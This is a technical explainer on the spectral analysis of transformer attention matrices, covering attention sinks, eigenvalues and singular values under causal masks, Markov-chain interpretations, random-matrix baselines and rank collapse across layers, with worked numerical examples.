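# Spectral Analysis of Transformer Attention

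## Attention matrices as graphs

Spectral analysis of transformer attention studies how information moves between the words of a text inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer contains many small units called attention heads, each of which produces a square table of numbers for a given text. Each number is the share of information that one piece of the text draws from another. Researchers treat this table as a network of weighted connections and compute its eigenvalues, singular values and eigenvectors, quantities from linear algebra that summarize the table. They use these quantities to compare models and to look for signs of faulty reasoning or hallucination (fluent but false output).

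### From a text to a matrix

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers). In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the architecture around attention, an operation that updates each vector using the others. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector so that scores don't grow with vector size.

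A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerators in row $i$, so the weights in a row are never negative and add up to 1. A matrix with this property is *row-stochastic*. The matrix $A$ of these weights is the head's *attention matrix*, and row $i$ shows how token $i$ divides its attention among the tokens. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side in each layer and stacked six such layers in each half of their model. Each head has its own learned matrices, and so its own $A$.

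Models that write text one token at a time also need a *causal mask*, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues apply the mask by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, every weight above the diagonal of $A$ is zero, so $A$ is lower triangular.

A three-token example is enough to show most of what follows:

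$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is invented for illustration, and all the figures derived from it are arithmetic on its nine entries. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0) whatever its score. Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 would produce the third token's row, since their exponentials are roughly 6, 3 and 1, and dividing by the total of 10 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the value vectors were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the head would output 10 for the first token, 12 for the second and 15 for the third.

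Each row of $A$ sums to 1, as in any attention matrix. The column sums are (2.4, 0.5, 0.1). A token's column sum is its *received attention*, the total weight that all tokens place on it. Because each row sums to 1, the received attention of $n$ tokens adds up to $n$ (here, 3). Its average is therefore always 1, and only its distribution can vary.

The mask alone causes some of the unevenness, because every token can attend to the first token but only the last token can attend to the last. If each of three tokens divided its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to, the column sums would be about 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The 2.4 in the example is higher than the 1.83 that equal attention would produce.

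### Attention sinks

Trained models also go beyond it, often by a wide margin. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term *attention sink* for tokens, usually the first few, that collect a large share of the attention without being important to the meaning. A sink appears as a vertical stripe in a picture of the matrix. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes it as a first-column entry far larger than any other in its row, repeated in many successive rows.

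Xiao and colleagues trace this pattern to the softmax. The weights in a row must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is a good match, so the surplus tends to go to the initial tokens, because nearly all later tokens can attend to them. Their experiment on Llama-2-13B suggests that the position of these tokens matters more than their content. When they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in the model's memory, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens plus the most recent 1,020 brought it down to 5.40, and replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60.

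Sinks can receive a large share of the attention in a matrix. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention falls on the token that marks the beginning of the sequence. In a model of 15 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured 46.7% on the first token when averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a sparse gate, which scales the output of each attention operation, eliminated sinks in models of one billion and 15 billion parameters.

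Researchers use different thresholds for what counts as a sink. Barbero and colleagues count a head as having one if the tokens place on average more than 0.3 of their attention on the first token. The example matrix meets this threshold, at 2.4/3 = 0.8. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, describes a stricter test, in which a token's received attention must exceed the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. Since the average is always 1 and no token can receive more than $n$, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could meet that threshold. Su and colleagues also require that a sink token carry little information, which $A$ alone doesn't show.

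### The graph and the direction of its edges

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. It is weighted if each edge has a number attached and directed if each edge has a start and an end. An attention matrix $A$ defines a weighted, directed graph whose nodes are the tokens and whose edge weights are the entries of $A$. The causal mask determines which edges can exist.

**When row $i$ attends to column $j$, this report draws the edge from $j$ to $i$**, the direction in which information flows. In row 3 of the example, the third token attends to the first with weight 0.6, so the first token's value vector travels to the third and the edge runs from the first token to the third. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (2026) use the same convention. *The Topological BERT* (2022) draws the edge the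 other way, from the attending token to the attended one.

The direction of the edges doesn't affect the entries of $A$, but it does change what the row and column sums are called. The *degree* of a node in a weighted graph is the sum of the weights of its edges, and in a directed graph each node has an in-degree for incoming edges and an out-degree for outgoing ones. If edges follow the flow of information, column sums are out-degrees, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) accordingly describes the first token as having the largest possible out-degree. If the edges are reversed, the same column sum is an in-degree. Calling it "received attention" avoids this ambiguity.

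### Eigenvalues, singular values and the Laplacian

An *eigenvector* of a square matrix is a non-zero vector that the matrix only rescales, without turning it off its line, and the *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. Take two tokens that each put 0.7 of their attention on themselves and 0.3 on each other (there is no causal mask in this case):

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

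Multiplying $P$ by the vector (1, 1) gives (1, 1), so 1 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.4, −0.4), so the other eigenvalue is 0.4. The set of eigenvalues is the *spectrum* of the matrix, though people often use the word loosely for singular values too.

*Singular values* measure stretching. The largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector; the full list consists of the square roots of the eigenvalues of $M^\top M$, where $M^\top$ is the transpose of $M$ (its rows turned into columns). For $P$ they are again 1 and 0.4, because $P$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Causal attention is a different matter. Suppose two tokens both attend only to the first:

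$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $S$ are 1 and 0. But $S$ sends the vector (1, 0), of length 1, to (1, 1), of length $\sqrt{2}$, so its singular values are $\sqrt{2}$ and 0. Eigenvalues and singular values aren't interchangeable when a matrix is asymmetric, as attention matrices usually are.

The *spectral gap* is the distance between the largest eigenvalue or singular value and the next one. For the eigenvalues of $P$ it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the two tokens start with the values 10 and 20, applying $P$ once gives 13 and 17, and applying it again gives 14.2 and 15.8. The difference shrinks by a factor of 0.4 each time, and a wider gap would shrink it faster. A gap means little unless the matrix is specified, since $A$, its rescaled versions and its Laplacian each have their own.

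The *graph Laplacian* is the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains the weights of an undirected graph and $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For $P$ both degrees are 1, so

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 0 and 0.6. The attention that each token pays to itself has cancelled out. The smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always 0, and some authors use "spectral gap" for the smallest one above it. Here that gives 0.6 again, but only because the degrees in $P$ all equal 1.

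The second-smallest Laplacian eigenvalue, counting repeats, measures how well connected the graph is. Three nodes in a chain, with edges of weight 1, give eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 3. Closing the chain into a triangle gives 0, 3 and 3, so the second-smallest rises from 1 to 3. Cutting one edge of the chain instead gives 0, 0 and 2, and the second zero means the graph is in two disconnected pieces.

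This definition requires an undirected graph, but $A$ defines a directed one. *Geometry of Reason* (2026), which looks for spectral signs of valid mathematical reasoning, treats $A$ as a directed graph, then symmetrizes it before taking the Laplacian. Other work rescales the columns of $A$ so that a sink does not dominate the rest.

### Why spectra

Barbero and colleagues point out that attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens, so it is the natural place to study how that mixing happens. They say a large language model has "hundreds or even thousands" of attention heads. Even BERT-base, a small language model by current standards, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a passage of 122 tokens produces 144 attention maps with 14,884 weights each, or over two million numbers in all. Some patterns are visible in these maps, but it is hard to judge by eye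 whether one map is more tightly connected than another, or by how much.

Summarizing each head or layer with a few numbers makes such comparisons routine. In *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers*, Noël (2025) reduced each layer to the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian and tracked how it changed between active and passive sentences in three model families and 20 languages. Renumbering the tokens doesn't change the eigenvalues, so they depend on the pattern of connections and not on the labels. However, very different maps can share the same few numbers.

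### What lies outside the attention matrix

A spectrum of $A$ describes routing, meaning which tokens attend to which and how strongly, but not the whole computation. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) state in *Self-Attention as Transport* that the rescaled attention matrix they study depends on the queries, the keys and the mask, "not on values".

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little if its value vector is short. Suppose that in the three-token example the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the other two have length 1. The third token gives the first a weight of 0.6 but receives a contribution of length 0.06 from it, compared with 0.3 from the second token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that short vectors offset large weights in BERT in this way. They measured the length of each weighted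 vector after the value and output transformations, over 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token that BERT places between passages had large attention weights but contributed little, because its vector tended to be shorter where its weight was higher (rank correlation −0.69).

Sinks in newer models can work similarly. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose value vector is the shortest of those they plotted, so the head adds almost nothing. A large entry in $A$ may therefore mean that the head is inactive. The weight is still informative, since attention given to the sink is unavailable to other tokens, but it would be a mistake to read it as a flow of content.

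The attention matrix $A$ also leaves out the *residual connection*, which adds each layer's attention output to the vector that the token already had. Because of this connection, a token keeps much of its own information even when its diagonal entry in $A$ is small. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes a common correction, attention rollout, which replaces $A$ with $0.5A + 0.5I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, this raises the third token's weight on itself from 0.1 to 0.55. The even split is an assumption, and the true balance depends on the lengths of the vectors. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) instead extends the measurement of vector lengths to the residual connection and the normalization step after it.

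Finally, each layer passes every token's vector through a small feed-forward network, also called an MLP. The MLP handles each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens and adds no edges to the graph. But it changes the vectors from which the next layer computes its queries, keys and values, and two models with identical attention matrices at one layer can transform the result in completely different ways.

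## Eigenvalues and singular values of a single attention matrix

Every attention matrix has 1 as an eigenvalue, whatever the text and whatever the model has learned. This follows from the softmax. Multiplying $A$ by the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1} = (1, \dots, 1)$ adds up each row, and each row adds up to 1, so

$$A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$$

No eigenvalue can be larger than this in absolute value (or in modulus, since an asymmetric matrix can have complex eigenvalues). Suppose $Av = \lambda v$, and let $v_i$ be the entry of $v$ that lies furthest from zero. Row $i$ of the equation is $\lambda v_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and its right-hand side is a weighted average of the entries of $v$. An average can't lie further from zero than the furthest of the numbers that go into it:

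$$|\lambda|\,|v_i| \le \sum_j A_{ij}|v_j| \le |v_i|$$

Dividing by $|v_i|$ gives $|\lambda| \le 1$.

The eigenvector $\mathbf{1}$ represents a state in which all tokens hold the same value, and averaging equal values leaves them unchanged. This holds for every head, so the eigenvalue 1 doesn't distinguish one head from another. Anything specific to a head must be in the other eigenvalues or in the eigenvectors.

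### What the causal mask does to the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of $A$ are the numbers $\lambda$ for which the determinant of $A - \lambda I$ is zero. Under a causal mask $A$ is lower triangular, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. For the three-token example the condition is

$$(1 - \lambda)(0.2 - \lambda)(0.1 - \lambda) = 0$$

so the eigenvalues are 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which are just the diagonal of $A$. A diagonal entry is the weight a token puts on itself. The complete set of eigenvalues of a causal head is therefore a list of self-attention weights, and the weights between different tokens don't enter into it at all.

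The eigenvalues omit much of the attention pattern. For example, replacing the third token's row (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with (0, 0.9, 0.1) does not change them from 1, 0.2 and 0.1. But the third token, which attended mostly to the first token, now attends almost entirely to the second, so the attention graph changes from a star to a chain.

The diagonal values take little compute to calculate and may well be a useful feature for a classifier. But they can't be read as a description of connectivity, as a spectrum usually is. In a causal head, the second-largest eigenvalue is the largest self-attention weight of any token after the first, so a single token that attends strongly to itself can determine the spectral gap of $A$ for the whole text.

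### Singular values and non-normality

The singular values of the example matrix are about 1.44, 0.27 and 0.05. The chain-shaped variant has the same eigenvalues, but its singular values are about 1.29, 0.91 and 0.02, so the second is more than three times as large.

Eigenvalues and singular values agree, up to sign or complex phase, when a matrix is *normal*, meaning that $AA^\top = A^\top A$. A normal matrix has eigenvectors at right angles. The example is far from normal. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 1), and the last two are only about 18 degrees apart.

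Eigenvectors that lean towards each other can cancel, which is how a matrix with no eigenvalue above 1 can still lengthen a vector. Take the vector (1, 0, 0), in which only the first token holds anything. In terms of the eigenvectors it is

$$(1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1) - (0, 1, 3) + 2\,(0, 0, 1)$$

The three terms largely cancel. Applying $A$ keeps the first term, multiplies the second by 0.2 and the third by 0.1, and the sum becomes (1, 0.8, 0.6). Its length grows from 1 to 1.41, even though no term has grown, because the second and third terms have shrunk and now cancel less of the first. In attention terms, the first token's content has spread to all three positions, which cannot be inferred from the eigenvalues.

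The discrepancy is easy to calculate for a causal head. The squared singular values of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, here 2.14. The squared eigenvalues add up to 1.05. The difference, 1.09, equals $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.3^2$, the sum of the squared weights below the diagonal. This difference is zero for a normal matrix, so a causal attention matrix is normal only if every token attends only to itself.

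Received attention limits the largest singular value $\sigma_1$. This value is at least 1, because $A$ maps $\mathbf{1}$ to itself, and at least the length of the longest column. By a standard inequality for matrix norms, it is at most the square root of the largest column sum. In the example, these bounds place $\sigma_1$ between 1.41 and 1.55. Its actual value is 1.44, almost all of which comes from the first column. The input direction that $A$ stretches most is about (0.98, 0.17, 0.03), which is nearly the first token alone.

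A sink therefore raises $\sigma_1$ substantially, and more so in longer texts. If the $n$ tokens of a text put an average share $m$ of their attention on the first token, the first column has norm at least $m\sqrt{n}$, and $\sigma_1$ is at least as large. With $m = 0.8$ and 1,000 tokens, $\sigma_1$ is at least 25. The mask alone has a much smaller effect. Equal attention to all permitted tokens gives a $\sigma_1$ of 1.22 for three tokens, and by Hardy's inequality, a classical result on running averages, $\sigma_1$ stays below 2 at any length.

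The smaller singular values contain information that column sums don't. As an extreme example, Dahlem and colleagues compare the identity matrix, where each token attends only to itself, with the uniform matrix, where each token attends equally to all. Every token has a received attention of 1 in both, but the second singular value is 1 for the identity matrix and 0 for the uniform matrix.

### Attention as a Markov chain

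A row-stochastic matrix is also the transition matrix of a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. In this chain, a walker on token $i$ moves to token $j$ with probability $A_{ij}$. The walker goes from the attending token to the attended one, opposite to the direction in which information flows. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) used Markov kernels, which generalize these matrices, as a building block for attention.

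If the row vector $\pi$ holds the probability of finding the walker on each token, the probabilities after one step are $\pi A$. A *stationary distribution* is one that a step leaves unchanged:

$$\pi A = \pi$$

It is thus a left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1. The right eigenvector for this eigenvalue is always $\mathbf{1}$, while the left one depends on the weights.

For bidirectional attention, in which tokens can attend both backwards and forwards, the stationary distribution can rank tokens differently from received attention. Consider an invented head without a mask:

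$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The column sums are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3, so the first token ranks highest by total attention received. The stationary distribution is about (0.41, 0.49, 0.10), which ranks the second token highest because the heavily attended first token gives most of its own attention to the second. Google's PageRank algorithm similarly gives a link from an important page more weight than a link from an obscure one.

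Under a causal mask this extra information disappears. The walker can only stay put or move to an earlier token, and it can never leave the first token, which attends only to itself. The last token receives probability only from itself and passes some of it to earlier tokens at each step, so its stationary probability must be zero. The same argument then applies to the token before it, and so on back to the second. In the three-token example, a walker who starts on a random token is on the first with probability 0.80 after one step, 0.95 after two and 0.99 after three. The stationary distribution is (1, 0, 0), and it would be the same without any sink. The exceptions are masks that also force a later token to attend only to itself, for example when several documents share one sequence and can't attend to each other. The eigenvalue 1 then repeats, and there are many stationary distributions.

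### Steady states in vision models

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* by Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) develops this reading the furthest. They point out that common ways of inspecting attention amount to a single step of the chain. Row $i$ is the distribution after one step from token $i$, and the column sums are, up to a constant factor, the distribution after one step from a uniform start. They propose taking more steps ("bounces") to include indirect attention. The limit of infinitely many steps is the stationary distribution, which they call TokenRank.

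The chain is certain to settle into a single limit if the walker can get from any token to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Attention matrices don't always meet these conditions, so Erel and colleagues borrow PageRank's correction, which ensures that they hold, and replace $A$ with

$$A' = \alpha A + (1 - \alpha)\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With probability $1 - \alpha$ the walker jumps to a random token. The correction would work on a causal matrix too, but it wouldn't rescue much. With $\alpha = 0.85$, a common choice for web pages, the three-token example gives about (0.87, 0.08, 0.05). As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this returns to (1, 0, 0), so the probability left for later tokens depends heavily on an arbitrary parameter.

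They also use the second-largest eigenvalue $\lambda_2$, which determines how slowly the effect of the chain's starting point fades. It is close to 1 when tokens form groups and attend mainly within them, because a walker stays in one group for a long time. Two tokens that each keep 0.95 of their attention and send 0.05 to the other have $\lambda_2 = 0.9$, compared with 0.4 for the earlier 0.7 and 0.3 split. In one head of the image model DINOv1, Erel and colleagues found $\lambda_2 = 0.44$ for a real image and 0.16 for random pixels. Since random transition matrices tend to have a very small $\lambda_2$, they guessed that heads with a larger one carry more information and gave those heads more weight when averaging.

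All the experiments use vision or image-generation models. The first used the image generator FLUX-Schnell to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 images. Two steps of the chain with $\lambda_2$ weighting gave a pixel accuracy of 84.12%, compared with 80.55% for a single step and 83.07% for the best earlier method. The earlier method scored slightly higher on the overlap between predicted and true regions (71.04 against 70.20). Without $\lambda_2$ weighting, two steps gave an accuracy of 84.00%, so nearly all of the gain over a single step came from the second step. A third step lowered accuracy to 79.25%, as the result drifted towards globally important tokens, which were usually background.

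Erel and colleagues compared TokenRank with column sums, which measure the attention each token receives, in two tests. In the first, a simple classifier had to identify the subject of an image from its attention map alone. In the second, they blocked attention to the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the model's own accuracy fell. A smaller area under the accuracy curve means that the ranking placed influential tokens closer to the top.

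| Model | Map classifier, column sums | Map classifier, TokenRank | Blocking (area), column sums | Blocking (area), TokenRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 75.52% | 77.50% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | 91.34% | 93.27% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| CLIP | 75.80% | 76.13% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| ViT | not tested | not tested | 0.27 | 0.26 |

TokenRank is ahead in every row, mostly by a small margin. It also improved a guidance method for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, bringing a standard measure of distance from real images down from 52.48 to 50.14, but the generator did better without any guidance, at 45.77. These results are reasonable grounds for using the stationary distribution in bidirectional vision models. They don't apply to causal language models, where every ordinary head has the same stationary distribution and $\lambda_2$ is just a diagonal entry.

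### What random attention looks like

Singular values avoid the problem with the diagonal, but a value such as 0.27 is hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained head would produce. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025) derive this baseline in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*. They assume a single head with no causal mask, query and key matrices with independent Gaussian entries, and token vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. The number of tokens $n$, the vector size $d$ and the size of the queries and keys all go to infinity in fixed proportion. A constant inverse temperature $\beta$ multiplies the scores before the softmax, so a larger $\beta$ makes attention sharper.

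Under these assumptions the largest singular value tends to 1, and almost all the others are of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The head is close to a plain average over all tokens, plus a small amount of noise. Work on how stacked attention layers lose rank with depth also starts from this gap between the largest singular value and the rest.

The main theorem describes the noise. Let $J$ be the matrix whose entries all equal $1/n$, let $S$ now be the matrix of scores, and let $Z$ be a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Then $\sqrt{n}(A - J)$ has the same limiting distribution of singular values as the much simpler matrix

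$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\beta S + \sqrt{e^{\beta^2} - 1 - \beta^2}\; Z\right)$$

The proof has three main steps. First, it replaces the softmax denominator in each row with a constant, because the denominator is a sum of many exponentials and so is almost the same in every row. Second, it subtracts the mean from the exponentials, which removes the averaging part. Third, it splits the exponential of each score into a part proportional to the score and a remainder that acts like independent noise in its effect on the singular values. At $\beta = 1$ the variance of an entry is $e - 1 \approx 1.72$, of which the scores account for 1 and the noise for 0.72.

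This result corrects a simpler model that treats the entries as independent before the rows are scaled to sum to 1. In that model the squared singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard curve for matrices of independent random numbers, and the singular values follow a quarter circle. But the $n^2$ scores come from only $n$ queries and $n$ keys, so they can't be independent. Hayase and colleagues prove that the true distribution extends past the Marchenko–Pastur edge of $4(e^{\beta^2} - 1)$. For 1,000 tokens at $\beta = 1$, that edge corresponds to a singular value of about 0.083, and the correct edge is somewhat higher. *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) still assumes the quarter circle. It also attributes the limit $\sigma_1 \to 1$ to row-stochasticity, but rows that sum to 1 only guarantee that $\sigma_1$ is at least 1. The limit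 is 1 because random attention also has column sums close to 1.

In simulations with $d = 1000$ and $\beta = 1$, the bulk of the singular values matched the prediction closely, but a few at the top didn't. Even excluding the largest, the simulated attention matrices had outliers that the linear model lacks and the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem also requires $\beta$ to stay fixed as the text gets longer. Hayase and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that it fails once $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. In their simulation at $\beta = 50$, each token put nearly all its weight on one other token. The squared singular values are then the numbers of tokens whose weight falls on each column. In the earlier two-token example, both tokens put their weight on the first, so the singular values were $\sqrt{2}$ and 0. If the weight falls on columns at random, these counts follow a Poisson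 distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of the singular values are zero. Sharp attention alone can therefore produce a low rank, even without a sink or training.

*Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) extends the theorem to the combined output of several heads. Hayase and Karakida compared prediction and simulation at the dimensions of seven published models, including BERT-base and GPT-3, and found average differences between 0.24% and 2.82%. The simulations used random weights rather than the models' trained weights.

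### How trained heads depart from the baseline

A head with a strong sink violates the baseline at once, since its largest singular value grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of settling at 1. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, explain why by writing $AA^\top$ as a sum over columns:

$$AA^\top = \sum_j a_j a_j^\top$$

where $a_j$ is column $j$ of $A$. Each column contributes one direction, with a strength equal to its squared length, so a sink column tends to dominate the sum. In the three-token example the strengths are 2.00, 0.13 and 0.01. If the value vectors have no preferred direction, the covariance of the head's outputs between tokens is proportional to $AA^\top$ and shows the same dominant direction.

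Kim and colleagues tested this on a trained one-billion-parameter Qwen model with gated attention, using 16 passages of 512 tokens. They took the attention output before the gate, calculated its covariance between tokens, and found eigenvalues above the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The leading eigenvector often lay close to the space spanned by the most attended columns, far closer than a random direction would. After the gate, directions strongly aligned with those columns kept 74% of their standardized covariance, and weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. Because they measured the product of attention and values, some of the structure may come from the values, and the results don't test the corrected law for $A$ itself.

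Training also changes the weights that produce the attention scores. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined these weights in 11 trained transformers and found singular values outside a random bulk. The query matrices had the most outliers. The value matrices showed no clean split between outliers and bulk in models where several heads share the same keys and values. Setting the outliers to zero in Mistral-7B lowered its scores on three benchmarks to near chance. Removing the same number of singular values from the bulk also lowered the scores, but by less. The baseline's assumption that query and key matrices are purely random fails for these models.

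When this structure appears is less certain. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) compared checkpoints of Pythia, a family of causal language models, with the Marchenko–Pastur law and concluded that the structure behind sinks emerges in the earliest training steps. They treat deviation from the law as a sign of non-random structure, but even random softmax attention deviates from it, and the causal mask adds a further deviation. The law also describes squared singular values, so comparing it with the eigenvalues of a causal $A$ would only test the diagonal. A fairer baseline would be the same model's attention before its first training step.

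### Multiplying attention across layers

So far each matrix has come from one layer. Attention rollout, which averages each layer's matrix with the identity to allow for the residual connection, multiplies the results across layers to estimate how much each final token draws on each input token. The averaging keeps the eigenvectors and moves every eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $(1 + \lambda)/2$. In the three-token example the eigenvalues go from 1, 0.2 and 0.1 to 1, 0.6 and 0.55. If a second layer has the same attention matrix, the rollout is

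$$(0.5A + 0.5I)^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.64 & 0.36 & 0 \\ 0.525 & 0.1725 & 0.3025 \end{pmatrix}$$

Products of lower triangular matrices are lower triangular, so the eigenvalues are again on the diagonal: 1, 0.36 and 0.3025. If the layers differ, each eigenvalue is the product of one token's diagonal entries across the layers. After 20 identical layers, the second eigenvalue would be about 0.00004, and more than 99.9% of every token's content would come from the first token.

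Without a causal mask, the eigenvectors of a rollout can be more informative. In *Pretraining Graph Transformers with Atom-in-a-Molecule Quantum Properties for Improved ADMET Modeling*, Fallani, Nugmanov and colleagues (2024) studied a 20-layer transformer whose tokens are the atoms of a molecule. They compared the rollout's eigenvectors with those of the Laplacian of the molecular graph, whose edges are chemical bonds. The first pair matches automatically, because the all-ones vector is an eigenvector of both matrices. Among the rest, they counted pairs with an overlap of at least 0.9 as matches, and multiplied the number of matches by the matched share of the remaining spectrum. Models pretrained to predict quantum properties of single atoms captured more of the Laplacian's low-frequency eigenvectors, which vary slowly from one atom to its neighbours. Fallani and colleagues acknowledge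 that the rollout only roughly approximates what the model does.

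## Spectral gap and rank collapse in stacked attention layers

Stacking attention layers repeats the averaging that a single attention matrix $A$ performs. If nothing else happened between the layers, the tokens' vectors would grow more alike until they were indistinguishable. Researchers call this *rank collapse*, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one, or *oversmoothing*, a term from research on graph neural networks. The eigenvalues of $A$ below 1 largely determine how fast the collapse happens. Real transformers have other components that slow or prevent it, and most research since 2021 is about how well they do so.

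### Why repeated averaging pulls tokens together

Each layer replaces a token's value with a weighted average of the previous values, using a row of $A$ as the weights. No new value can therefore be above the previous maximum or below the previous minimum, so the range of values can only shrink or stay the same. It must shrink if every row gives some weight to the same token, because all the new values then include a share of that token's value.

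Consider an invented head with two tokens and no causal mask:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. If the tokens start with the values 10 and 20 and every layer applies $C$, they develop as follows:

| Layers applied | First token | Second token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 14 | 2.5 |
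| 3 | 11.75 | 13 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 11.875 | 12.5 | 0.625 |

The difference halves each time because of the second eigenvalue. Written in terms of the eigenvectors of $C$, the starting values are

$$(10, 20) = 12\,(1, 1) + (-2, 8)$$

Each layer leaves the first part unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.5, so both tokens approach 12. The value 12 is the average of the starting values weighted by the stationary distribution of $C$, (0.8, 0.2).

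With more tokens there are more fading parts, and the slowest to fade is multiplied by $|\lambda_2|$ at each layer, so a wide gap between 1 and $|\lambda_2|$ makes collapse fast. In the causal three-token example, $\lambda_2$ is 0.2, and the values (10, 20, 30) become (10, 12, 15) after one layer, (10, 10.4, 11.1) after two, and (10, 10.08, 10.23) after three. All three tokens converge to the first token's value.

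Real layers have different attention matrices, and their second eigenvalues don't generally multiply, but singular values can be multiplied to give a bound. Let $J$ again be the matrix whose entries all equal $1/n$, so that $I - J$ subtracts the mean from a vector. The largest singular value of $(I - J)A$ is the greatest factor by which one layer can multiply the overall size of the tokens' deviations from their mean, and the product of these factors bounds the change over several layers. If the columns of $A$ also sum to 1, the factor is the second-largest singular value of $A$.

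This factor can exceed 1, so a single layer doesn't necessarily smooth the token values. Suppose four tokens have values 10, 20, 15 and 15. The first and third put 0.97 of their attention on the first token, the second and fourth put 0.97 on the second, and all remaining weights are 0.01. One layer gives 10.2, 19.8, 10.2 and 19.8. The range shrinks slightly, but the sum of squared deviations from the mean rises from 50 to 92 because the two tokens that started at the mean move to opposite ends of the range. The two groups eventually merge, but $\lambda_2$ is 0.96, so about 13% of the difference between them would remain after 50 such layers.

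### Collapse in attention-only networks

The matrices above were fixed, whereas a transformer computes its attention from the tokens themselves. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this can make collapse much faster. They subtract from the token matrix $X$ the closest matrix with identical rows, and study the size of the remainder $R$. For one attention head,

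$$\|R_{\text{new}}\| \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\,\|R\|^3$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the weight matrices and $d_{qk}$ is the number of entries in a query or key.

The cube appears because $R$ enters the calculation three times. When tokens are nearly alike, so are their queries and keys, and the part of the scores that makes one row of $A$ differ from another depends on $R$ once through the queries and once through the keys. The values bring in $R$ a third time. If the constant were 1, a remainder of 0.1 would fall to at most 0.001 after one layer and $10^{-9}$ after two. The bound guarantees collapse only when the remainder is already small, though Dong and colleagues observed it well outside that range.

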